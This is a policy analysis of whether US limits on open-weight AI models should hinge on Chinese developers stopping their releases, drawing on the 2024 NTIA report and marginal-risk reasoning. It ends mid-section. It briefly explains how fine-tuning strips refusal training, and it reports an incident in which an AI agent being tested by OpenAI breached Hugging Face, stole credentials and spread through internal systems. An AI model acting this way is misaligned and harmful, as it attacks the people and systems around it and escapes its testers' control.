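# Trigger-based US limits on open-weight AI models that depend on foreign releases

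## Open-weight models and the 2024 recommendation to monitor and be ready to act

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights of a closed model stay private, and people can use it only through a service run by its developer or a partner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

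US policy leaves developers free to publish model weights. One way to keep that freedom while preparing for it to become too dangerous is a trigger, a condition set in advance that starts a specified policy change once it is met. If the condition depended on foreign releases, the United States would leave American releases alone until foreign developers, mainly Chinese ones, changed what they publish. It would then introduce testing before release, licensing, or release thresholds (levels of training compute or tested capability above which a release comes under a rule). The official document closest to this idea is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The report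 advised against limits on open weights for the time being and urged the government to build the means to impose them later if the risks grew.

### Why a release cannot be undone

To publish weights, a developer usually uploads them to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where others download copies. The developer can later delete the original upload but not the copies, and anyone who has a copy can share it. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it. NTIA cited this case to show how little removing weights from a hosting site would achieve. Supporters of open weights do not dispute that developers lose control of weights once they are released. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry statement in favor of such releases, concedes this point.

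The largest models need data-center hardware, so many of the people who run them rent it from cloud companies, which can receive legal orders. For that reason, NTIA treated a model's size and popularity as important to whether takedown requests would work. Such requests do little about a government or a well-funded group that has its own hardware.

Safeguards do not survive publication well either. The developer of a closed model can screen what users type and what the model returns, and its staff can watch for misuse and cut people off. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests more often. Publication ends the developer's screening and monitoring at once, since whoever runs the download decides what screening to use, if any. The refusal training is almost as easy to undo. Withers (2024) explained in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written on behalf of the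 Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that safety training shifts the weights to make refusals more likely but mostly leaves the underlying ability in place. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, training it further on examples in which it complies, and the refusals fade. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

Users also get around the safeguards on closed models with clever prompts, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a programming interface. But NTIA argued that the provider of a closed model can respond, for instance by screening the data that customers submit, while nobody can respond when the weights are open. Withers added that fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous than it was at release. A state with a private collection of software exploits could train an open model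 on them and obtain a hacking tool that the developer never built or tested.

A limit can therefore work only before publication, and there is only one such chance for each capability. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, still sees a use for export controls, but only at particular chokepoints.

### Why the strongest open models are Chinese

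In October 2022 the United States cut off Chinese labs' supply of the most powerful training chips, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. At first, many Chinese labs caught up by building on Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, published R1, a model that reasons step by step. Its capability and efficiency shocked investors around the world. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, started to publish the weights of some of its flagship models.

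*Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives several explanations for why Chinese developers release open models. They have concentrated on models that need little computing power and that customers can adapt, which suits open release. They are trying various ways to earn revenue from wide adoption, though it is uncertain whether these will last. The Chinese government has given substantial support, which it could withdraw. The chip shortage plausibly matters too, because a company with few chips has some reason to let customers run its models on their own chips.

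American companies have moved toward keeping their models closed. Withers expected in 2024 that training costs, then heading past a billion dollars per model, would discourage companies from giving weights away, and pointed to Mistral, which had published its earlier flagships but kept Mistral Large closed. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* describes the resulting split between closed American models and open Chinese ones. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) lists four Chinese models (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8) among the most capable open-weight models in September 2026.

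How long this lasts depends partly on the Chinese government. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in a speech for encouraging open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) finds that the rest of the speech put equal weight on security and control, and that the balance between these and openness is still undecided, though some observers took the matter as settled. China's draft export controls of October 2026 have made the question more pressing.

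### The parts of a trigger policy

A drought rule is a familiar example of a trigger. A water authority measures a reservoir's level every week. If the level falls below 40 percent, the authority bans lawn watering until the level has stayed above 60 percent for a month.

The reservoir level is the *indicator*, the quantity or event that someone watches. The 40 percent mark is the *threshold*, the value at which the condition holds. (This differs from a release threshold, which determines which models a rule covers once it is in force.) The water authority is the *decision-maker*. The watering ban is the *reserve measure*, the limit that stays unused until the threshold is met, and the month above 60 percent is the *exit condition*. Without a threshold, a rule only commits the decision-maker to think about the problem. If it has no exit condition, the ban is permanent once it starts.

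A trigger is harder to design for open weights than for reservoirs, because a watering ban still saves water if it comes a week late, while a limit imposed a week after a model's release does nothing about that model. The indicator therefore has to change before the harm occurs.

### What NTIA weighed in 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights and report back with recommendations. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report that July. The report covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make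 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the availability of weights, continuously evaluate the field and build the capacity to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

Restrictions could have included a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licenses for firms that receive weights, or staged release to progressively more users. NTIA saw possible benefits in keeping models trained on biological data away from people seeking to make weapons, and in denying rival states models to build on. It listed more drawbacks than benefits. Outsiders would lose the ability to inspect advanced models, and safety research would suffer. Investment and talent might move to more permissive countries. A badly chosen cutoff could also miss real harms, because people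 make abusive sexual imagery with open models far below ten billion parameters, smaller than those the order covered. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

A hands-off policy would burden developers least, and the government could go further and support open models through subsidies and procurement. But officials would then know little about the risks as they developed and have few ways to address them.

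NTIA chose the middle option, which was to monitor and be ready to act. This would give the government time to hire experts, learn to test models and aim any later measure at a specific risk. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring costs public money and burdens companies, especially small ones, and that forced disclosure can expose trade secrets. It also acknowledged that monitoring done badly could use up funds without reducing the risks much.

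### Why the evidence supported neither limits nor a promise of none

The report's conclusion has two halves. The evidence did not justify limits, and it did not show that limits would never be justified.

For the first half of the recommendation, NTIA counted only marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. It found that no model available in 2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, since free hacking tools had been spreading for years. It also argued that a ban would cut off research that might produce better evidence.

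The recommendation to be ready to act rested on how quickly the field was changing. NTIA singled out better multi-step reasoning as a change that could make future models riskier in weapons work. Six months later, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model. Its release shows how soon a judgment about current models can go out of date, though it does not show that R1 was dangerous.

NTIA also identified a weakness in its own method. Because researchers mostly study models that are already public, proof that a capability is too dangerous to publish might appear only after someone has published it. NTIA's answer was to look for leading indicators, which are signs of capabilities that open-weight models will gain.

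### Three steps and a list of indicators

NTIA's program ran in three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, act on the result.

To collect evidence, the report recommended standard methods of testing and auditing, compulsory where the law allowed, along with government research and grants for outside researchers. It also recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become public, and publish the results as far as possible. This step centered on a portfolio of risk cases, each with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

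NTIA named several kinds of indicators. Some describe a model, such as whether it can act on its surroundings as an agent or how often it makes things up. Others describe conditions in society, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily someone can buy the physical materials for a weapon. The leading indicators were the abilities of the best closed models, because open models tend to match them within months or years, and the relative speed at which open and closed models improve.

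That last comparison gives the indicator most relevant to a trigger, the open-closed gap, which is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. NTIA called it the "policymaking runway". When a closed model first shows a worrying ability, the government has roughly the length of the gap to decide whether open models should be allowed to have it too. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the gap was four to seven months for cyber capabilities. That is shorter than the nine months NTIA's own report took from executive order to publication. Because Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, the length of the gap depends largely on companies that a US release limit would not bind.

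NTIA warned against relying on any single number to decide which models deserve attention. Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 outscored the seventy-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although only Llama 2 was large enough to meet the order's definition. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA listed ten factors to weigh together, including training compute, the type of training data, tested capabilities and the number of users.

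The government would act when a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The possible measures ranged from banning all distribution of a model, to allowing hosted access without publishing the weights, to steps that don't restrict the weights, such as controls on physical materials or better filters against fraudulent email. NTIA wrote that limits on weights would heavily burden the open ecosystem and should require significant evidence.

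### The monitoring template

An appendix works through one example, the risk that AI models will enable more people to build a weapon. This would make it likelier that a malicious person inside the United States builds one. The two indicators are how much training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. To estimate both, experts would test leading open and closed models and judge how much help they give, including whether they can suggest substitutes for controlled materials.

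The two answers lead to a cell in a grid, and the cell holds the options that the responsible agency may consider:

| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
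| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models with sensitive data.

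Limits on models appear in 11 of the 16 cells, but they are the only option in just two, where an average person or a hobbyist could build the weapon even though the law already controls the materials tightly. In the other nine, the agency could act on the materials instead. The grid reflects NTIA's general view that the weights are often the wrong place to intervene.

The grid has no entry for what other countries publish. If a hobbyist could build the weapon with help from a Chinese open-weight model, and no American open model came close to providing that help, the case would fall in the same cell as if the model were American. "Restrict open model weights" would still be an option, although limiting American developers would not affect the hobbyist's access to the Chinese model. A trigger based on foreign releases would need a third question about whether the dangerous capability comes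 from someone the United States can regulate.

NTIA stressed that the template illustrates a way of deciding and does not propose actual thresholds.

### Foreign developers in the report

In 2024, NTIA saw foreign developers chiefly as users of American weights. It wrote that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models made elsewhere. Countries of concern, the official term for rival states such as China, could use these models to save the cost of training their own, learn from the design, and adapt them for target recognition or drone swarms without the American developer's knowledge. They could also get around US chip controls, because downloading a finished model takes fewer chips than training one. But widely available American models might also draw other countries into an American ecosystem and lead developing countries to rely less on models from countries of concern.

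By December 2025, Stanford HAI judged that Chinese models, especially open-weight language models, seemed to have caught up with or even passed their global counterparts in capability and adoption. The concern that American open weights would give China a shortcut has weakened somewhat, because Chinese companies have good open models of their own, while concern about what American users download from China, to which NTIA gave much less attention, has grown.

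### What NTIA left blank

Of the five parts of a trigger, the 2024 recommendation is strong only on indicators. It has no numerical thresholds, no timetable for checking the indicators, no deadline for acting on them and no exit condition. The decision-maker is "the federal government" or, in the template, whichever agency is responsible for the risk in question. The reserve measure is a list of options, and NTIA said it had not examined questions of legal authority in detail. Even if a threshold were crossed, nobody would be obliged to act, because the recommendation is only that the government "should consider" intervening.

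Some of this vagueness was deliberate and defensible. The Llama example shows how quickly a fixed number can become outdated, and NTIA wanted specialists in each field to set the thresholds. But developers cannot plan around a vague rule, and officials who would rather not act can always conclude that the risks do not yet *substantially* outweigh the benefits. NTIA itself said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, which is a more basic obstacle.

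### What became of the recommendation

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the NTIA report. The report remained available, but the new administration leaned toward openness. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wanted developers to make open-weight models freely available worldwide to download and modify, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025). The plan also directed the Commerce Department to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. This differs from the monitoring NTIA recommended, because officials can't use those findings to determine whether a model is dangerous or whether its developer is about to stop publishing.

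In a fact sheet, NTIA called for an "ongoing program" to collect evidence, evaluate it and act. No such program appears to be running. The public references to it date from 2024 and concern the proposal, though an agency may have begun the work without announcing it.

The government does have some capacity to test models. NTIA had counted on the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test leading models before and after release. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it now appears to have become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that raised concerns about the center's independence.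 Those concerns also apply to triggers, because outsiders have less reason to trust a reading of the indicator if the people responsible for it answer to someone who wants a particular result.

The nearest thing to a working indicator and threshold came from a separate policy in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

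The order specifies two things that NTIA left open. It names a decision-maker, and it gave agencies 60 days to set up the tests and the framework. The measure is voluntary, and a clause in the order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The 2026 framework, as the White House presented it to companies in August, did not cover models with public weights, and the White House did not release the text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either criterion, and various officials share the review with no single office in charge. NTIA had recommended testing models before their weights become public and publishing the results where possible.

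The exclusion looked unstable from the start. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that open models could join the framework once they reached frontier-level capability. That would be a kind of trigger, with capability as the indicator and voluntary pre-release review as the measure. It is hard for outsiders to check whether this took effect, because the framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump later that month is also voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump,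 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Who has proposed tying US limits to foreign releases

No one seems to have published a proposal for a complete trigger, in which a stated change in foreign releases would put a stated limit on American releases into effect. Some proposals partly resemble this.

The closest match is a single sentence in Withers's April 2024 comments to NTIA. Withers suggested that, as long as the American lead lasted, a potentially attractive strategy would be to encourage the spread of American models near or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and discourage the spread of the most advanced ones. This ties American openness to a foreign benchmark that moves over time, but Withers did not specify how to test for equivalence, who would decide, or how to discourage the spread of a model. The benchmark is also what Chinese models can do, whether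 or not their weights are public, so the ceiling on American releases would keep rising if Chinese companies kept improving their models but stopped publishing them. Such a ceiling would have restrained American developers in 2024, but it would probably restrain few of them now that the leading open models are Chinese.

Other proposals set conditions that do not depend on foreign releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) ties the degree of openness to a risk assessment of the model and to demonstrated safety. The August idea of covering open models at frontier capability is likewise based on the model's capability, not its country of origin.

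Another group of measures responds to Chinese releases but would not limit what American developers can publish. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists some that the administration has weighed. One would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would have used the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties subject to special license requirements, to cut off US access. Officials also considered an advisory against using Chinese models.

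Other writers draw the opposite lesson from Chinese strength and see foreign releases as a reason to help American developers publish more. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority to avoid ceding the field to China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for those who meet set conditions.

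A trigger based on foreign releases therefore extends NTIA's reasoning, but NTIA did not propose it. NTIA held that a limit should address only the risk that a new release adds to what people can already download, and that if other capable countries do not restrict weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. Together, these premises imply that the value of an American limit depends on what foreign developers publish, so a change abroad is a reason to reconsider the question. NTIA did not draw that conclusion or name any foreign release as an indicator, and it listed its point about other countries among the arguments against restricting weights at all.

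## Deciding whether a foreign closure should tighten or loosen US policy

A foreign closure would occur if China's leading AI companies stopped publishing their best models and the stop lasted. They might stop because a law forbade it or because they expected to earn more by keeping the weights private. Webster notes that observers have predicted a closure since DeepSeek released R1, but as of August 2026 the releases had continued.

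A foreign closure would be a reason to revisit US policy, but people disagree about whether to tighten or loosen it. American weights might become the best available for download, which seems like a reason to restrict them. But users around the world would also have lost their main supplier, which seems like a reason for American companies to publish more. Some researchers think governments should disregard foreign releases and judge each model by how dangerous it proves in testing.

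Tightening would mean putting the reserve measure into effect. Because there is no federal limit to lift, loosening would mean either promoting releases through subsidies or government purchasing, or promising not to use the reserve measure.

### What marginal risk measures

Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the standard that NTIA applied in 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined it as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. The idea comes from an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers, which recommended the same comparison, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening.

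The 2024 paper turned this idea into a six-step procedure modeled on threat analysis in computer security. An analyst names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and works out how much of that harm happens without open models and how well existing defenses cope. The analyst then estimates what open models add, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. An analyst who doesn't compare the harm with and without open models can easily overstate the danger. For example, open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but much of it is already on the public internet.

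Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk. The researchers themselves judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because attackers already had good tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because amateurs can run a fine-tuned image model on an ordinary laptop and the developer cannot stop them. The estimate for software flaws dates from early 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

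The result also depends on which baseline the analyst chooses, and the framework allows a hypothetical one. For a trigger based on foreign releases, the baseline has to include the open-weight models that foreign developers have already published and those they will probably publish soon, and a closure removes only the latter.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the expected models matter. All the numbers in it are invented. An American company publishes a model that criminals use to cause an extra $10 million of damage a month. Five months later a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model. From then on the criminals could do the same damage with the Chinese model, so the American release no longer adds anything. Its marginal harm is the monthly rate, h, times the number of months until the foreign equal appears, T:

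h × T = $10 million × 5 = $50 million

Now suppose the Chinese company has stopped publishing, and the next equal model comes from another country after 18 months. The marginal harm is $10 million × 18, or $180 million. The closure has made releasing the same American model 3.6 times as harmful.

T is related to the open-closed gap but not identical to it. If an American company published a model as good as the best closed ones, T would be roughly the time foreign open models take to catch up with the closed frontier. The UK estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities suggests five months is a reasonable figure for that case. T would be shorter for a weaker model, and zero if an equal foreign model were already out. Eighteen months is also plausible. In a comment quoted in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the Center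 for AI Policy put the lag between closed and open models at about a year and a half in 2024.

Treating h as constant is a simplification, since defenders may fix the flaws that a model finds and attackers may get better at using the model. NTIA thought marginal risks would be extremely difficult to quantify even with perfect predictions of model performance. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing what a closure changes than for estimating actual damage.

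It also leaves out benefits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, too, has no way to weigh the benefits a release adds against the risks. But most benefits also last only as long as T. If a hospital could switch to an equal Chinese model after five months, the American release gave it five months of extra benefit. If b is the monthly benefit, the net value of a release is (b − h) × T. A longer T increases the magnitude of this value without changing its sign.

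Take two more invented models, each of which causes $10 million of harm a month:

| Model | Monthly benefit | Net value if T is 5 months | Net value if T is 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | $14 million | +$20 million | +$72 million |
| Model that excels at hacking | $6 million | −$20 million | −$72 million |

Suppose restricting a model costs $50 million in testing, delay and administration, and a company will publish one only if it gets a $50 million subsidy. Neither expense is worthwhile when T is five months, but both are when T is 18 months. At 18 months, restricting the hacking model avoids $72 million of net harm, and subsidizing the general assistant brings $72 million of net benefit. A closure thus increases the net harm or benefit of every release, and the right response can differ from one model to the next.

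### The argument for tightening

American developers can currently tell critics that China will release an equally capable model anyway. After a closure, that argument would no longer hold for any model better than those already public. A US limit on such a model would keep its capabilities from people who could not download an equivalent elsewhere, at least for a while.

NTIA also expected rivals to learn from American open models. Its *Geopolitical Considerations* noted that leading labs had already built models of similar ability on Llama 2's architecture. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling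 for a bill that could have effectively barred American developers from releasing open weights.

American and Chinese companies now borrow from each other's open-weight models. For example, Nvidia offers a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). After a closure, Chinese labs could keep downloading American weights while American companies got no new Chinese ones. Chinese labs would also keep any techniques they learned from those weights, so the harm would not end after T months.

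How much Chinese labs would gain from American open models depends on how good those models are. Chinese labs would keep developing models after they stopped publishing them, and a lab with a better private model has little to learn from a weaker American one. For now, American labs treat open models as a side project, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), so Chinese labs would gain little from American releases.

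Chinese labs would gain much more if American open models pulled well ahead. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders put their country roughly two years behind the United States because it lacks computing power. A trained American model would be valuable to labs this short of chips.

### What a closure leaves in place

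Chinese companies could not take back weights they have already published, so a closure would freeze the foreign baseline at the level of the last good release.

This considerably narrows the argument for tightening. If the best published Chinese model scores 60 on a test of some dangerous ability, an American model that scores 55 still adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do after a closure. Restricting it would disadvantage American users without protecting anyone. The closure matters only for American models that score above 60, so a limit that applied to every large American model after a closure would mostly catch harmless releases.

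The frozen baseline can still rise a little, because users fine-tune old weights and build better software around them that lets the same model carry out longer and harder tasks. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 200,000 derivative models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Most people adapt models for ordinary purposes, but the same methods can make a model better at dangerous tasks. An evaluator measuring the baseline a year after a closure should therefore test the best modified versions rather than rely on the original scores.

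New American models would meanwhile move further above the baseline with each generation. There might be nothing worth restricting the day after a closure but a great deal a year later. This is a reason to have a closure trigger a period of testing instead of an automatic limit.

Other suppliers would also remain. Brookings names Mistral in France, and CNAS names Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates. T depends on the fastest foreign developer still publishing, so if a European company could match an American release in eight months, T would be eight months whatever China did. But these suppliers are far smaller. Hedlin cites one count in which the United States developed 59 significant AI models last year, China 35, and France and the United Kingdom one each. The count includes both closed and open models, but it suggests that T would grow considerably without China.

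A closure might also be partial. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving toward a tiered system in which companies could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The draft export controls of October 2026 may also leave room for this, since Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say companies could still export the restricted technologies if they followed the rules. Under such a system, most foreign users would still have a Chinese supplier, but an American release with the most dangerous abilities would stand out more than it does today. That would strengthen the case for limiting a few very capable models and weaken the argument that the world needs a replacement for Chinese models.

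### The argument for promoting American releases

Many people outside China rely on its open models. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, ahead of American ones, but adds that downloads alone do not translate into products or revenue. One developer may download a model many times, and a company may try one briefly and never use it again.

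Government projects are better evidence of lasting use. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 AI projects backed by governments outside the United States and China, 50 of which are large language models. The developers of 40 of these models disclose how they built them, and 23 of the 40 models started at least partly from an existing open-weight model. That shows a broad dependence on open weights, though not only on Chinese ones. Sharma notes that the main regional models in Southeast Asia mix American and Chinese bases to avoid depending on either country.

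These projects could all keep running after a closure. As Sharma points out, countries depend on the next release, not on the weights they already hold. A ministry that built a legal assistant on a Chinese model could keep using it, but the assistant would slowly fall behind closed services. Eventually the ministry would have to find another base model or pay for access to a closed one.

American companies could supply that base, though Hedlin doubts that closed American models could do so alone, because open models are often cheaper and many organizations want to keep their data on their own systems. Hedlin proposes that the US government set performance and safety criteria for open models and promise to pay American labs that meet them, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Agencies that benefit from running their own models would prefer American open ones, and leading closed labs would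 sell smaller developers the right to train on their models' outputs. The program could also spread safer methods. Hedlin expects American researchers to be better placed to remove dangerous abilities from open models and to build guardrails that users cannot easily remove.

Some of the usual arguments for American openness would lose their force after a closure. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would send users to Chinese models. That is a serious objection while Chinese companies keep publishing, but after a closure there would be no new Chinese open-weight models for users to adopt. Hedlin argues that the US and Chinese governments could more easily agree on mutual safety standards if companies in both countries published frontier models. A closure would remove this reason too, unless Chinese companies resumed publishing.

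It is also uncertain whether American companies would replace Chinese ones. A closure would give them more potential users, but open-weight labs would still have trouble raising money while giving their main product away. Chinese companies might also keep many of their users as paying customers. Sharma observes that Alibaba already gives Qwen away to bring people to its cloud service. After a closure, it could offer them the next version there. But switching is still fairly easy. Sharma describes today's dependence as shallow because a ministry could retrain on an American model within a few months. American developers could therefore win such users quickly, but they could lose them quickly too.

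A reserve measure makes this harder. Governments that had just lost one supplier would want to know whether the next might stop too, and they have some reason to doubt Washington, which introduced a cap on the computing power available to developing countries and withdrew it within five months. If a Chinese closure also triggered an American limit, they would lose two sources of new models in quick succession. The formula leaves out this harm, which would be smaller if the limit covered only a few dangerous abilities and foreign governments knew in advance which ones.

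### What defenders would lose

People who protect computer systems also use open models, as an intrusion at Hugging Face showed in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system hid malicious code in a dataset, got it running on one of the company's servers, collected login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. It carried out many thousands of actions.

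To work out what had happened, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first used commercial services to try leading closed models, which Brookings identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

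This is a single case, from a company whose business is hosting open models. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported that the intruder was a model OpenAI was testing, so this was not a case of criminals misusing open weights.

GLM-5.2 would have stayed on Hugging Face after a closure, but problems would come later, when attackers had newer models and the best open model available to defenders was a year or two old. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated flaw-finding as low partly because they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Providers of closed models could help by giving approved investigators versions with fewer guardrails, but investigators would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

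It is hard to say whether b or h is larger for cyber capabilities, because the skill that lets a model find a way into a system also helps the system's owner find and fix the weakness. The balance is probably worse for biological weapons, because a hospital gains little from a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A closure could therefore justify limiting models with advanced biological abilities while supporting open models that help with cyber defense.

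### The argument for ignoring foreign releases

*Beyond the Binary* argues that a model's openness should depend on demonstrated safety. It warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not prove safety, and that one company can publish a model with little testing even if another would consider it too dangerous to release. On this view, a closure in China is irrelevant because it does not change what an American model can do.

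Under a rule of this kind, a developer could test its model and know whether the limits applied, without having to guess what Chinese companies will do next year. Chinese officials would also have no way to influence the rule. If a Chinese closure automatically led to American limits, Beijing could weaken American open-weight companies by restricting its own.

Marginal reasoning is also flawed when several countries use it at once. Suppose an American and a Chinese company have equally dangerous models, and each expects the other to publish. Each can correctly calculate that its own release would add no harm, so both publish, and the world suffers the full $10 million of harm a month. They could have prevented this if both had held back. A rule based only on tested danger avoids this problem if other countries adopt it too.

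A test of how dangerous a model is cannot show whether restricting it would reduce harm. If an equivalent Chinese model is already public, restricting the American one protects almost nobody, even if the test finds it very dangerous. The pathogen example from Kapoor and colleagues shows the same problem on a smaller scale, since a model can look dangerous in isolation while providing only information that people could find online.

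Suppose again that a limit costs $50 million. If T is five months, the limit is worthwhile only for a model that does more than $10 million of net harm a month. If T is 18 months, the threshold falls to about $2.8 million. A closure that lengthens T from five months to 18 therefore changes the answer only for models whose monthly net harm is between those two figures. A model that could do far more damage, such as one that could give real help with a weapon of mass destruction, would justify a limit even if a foreign equal were only five months away. For models below the lower figure, a limit would not be worth its cost in either case.

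The argument for ignoring foreign releases is strongest for the worst dangers, because even a short delay is valuable. Officials would do better to restrict models that pose these dangers without waiting for a foreign closure, provided that no equally capable model is already public. A trigger based on foreign releases is more useful for moderate dangers, where a limit makes sense only if it will hold back a capability for a long time.

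### The facts that decide the direction

Officials could not settle the direction once and for all when they wrote the trigger, because it depends on facts that may change before a closure happens. They could, however, say in advance which facts they would check:

| Question | Answer that favors a limit | Answer that favors promotion |
|---|---|---|
| How do the best American open models compare with published foreign ones on dangerous tasks? | Clearly better | Equal or worse |
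| How soon would another foreign supplier match an American release? | After a year or more | Within a few months |
| Does the ability in question help attackers or defenders more? | Attackers | Defenders |
| Which Chinese models have stopped coming out? | Only the most capable | Most models that ordinary users need |
| Could Chinese labs learn much from American open models? | Yes, because their private models are weaker | No, because their private models are as good or better |

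The answers may conflict. A slow foreign rival, for example, increases both the harm from releasing a harmful model and the value of releasing a useful one.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing tomorrow, how American open models compare with those already published would matter most. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and would stay available, so an immediate American limit would apply to few models, while foreign users would look for a new supplier. This favors promoting American open models at first, with safety criteria attached to the funding. The case for a limit would grow once American open models became clearly better than the last Chinese releases at something that helps attackers more than defenders.

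## Defining when a foreign country has stopped releasing its best models

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, US officials would not know right away, because a lab that has given up on open releases looks at first just like one that is still training its next model.

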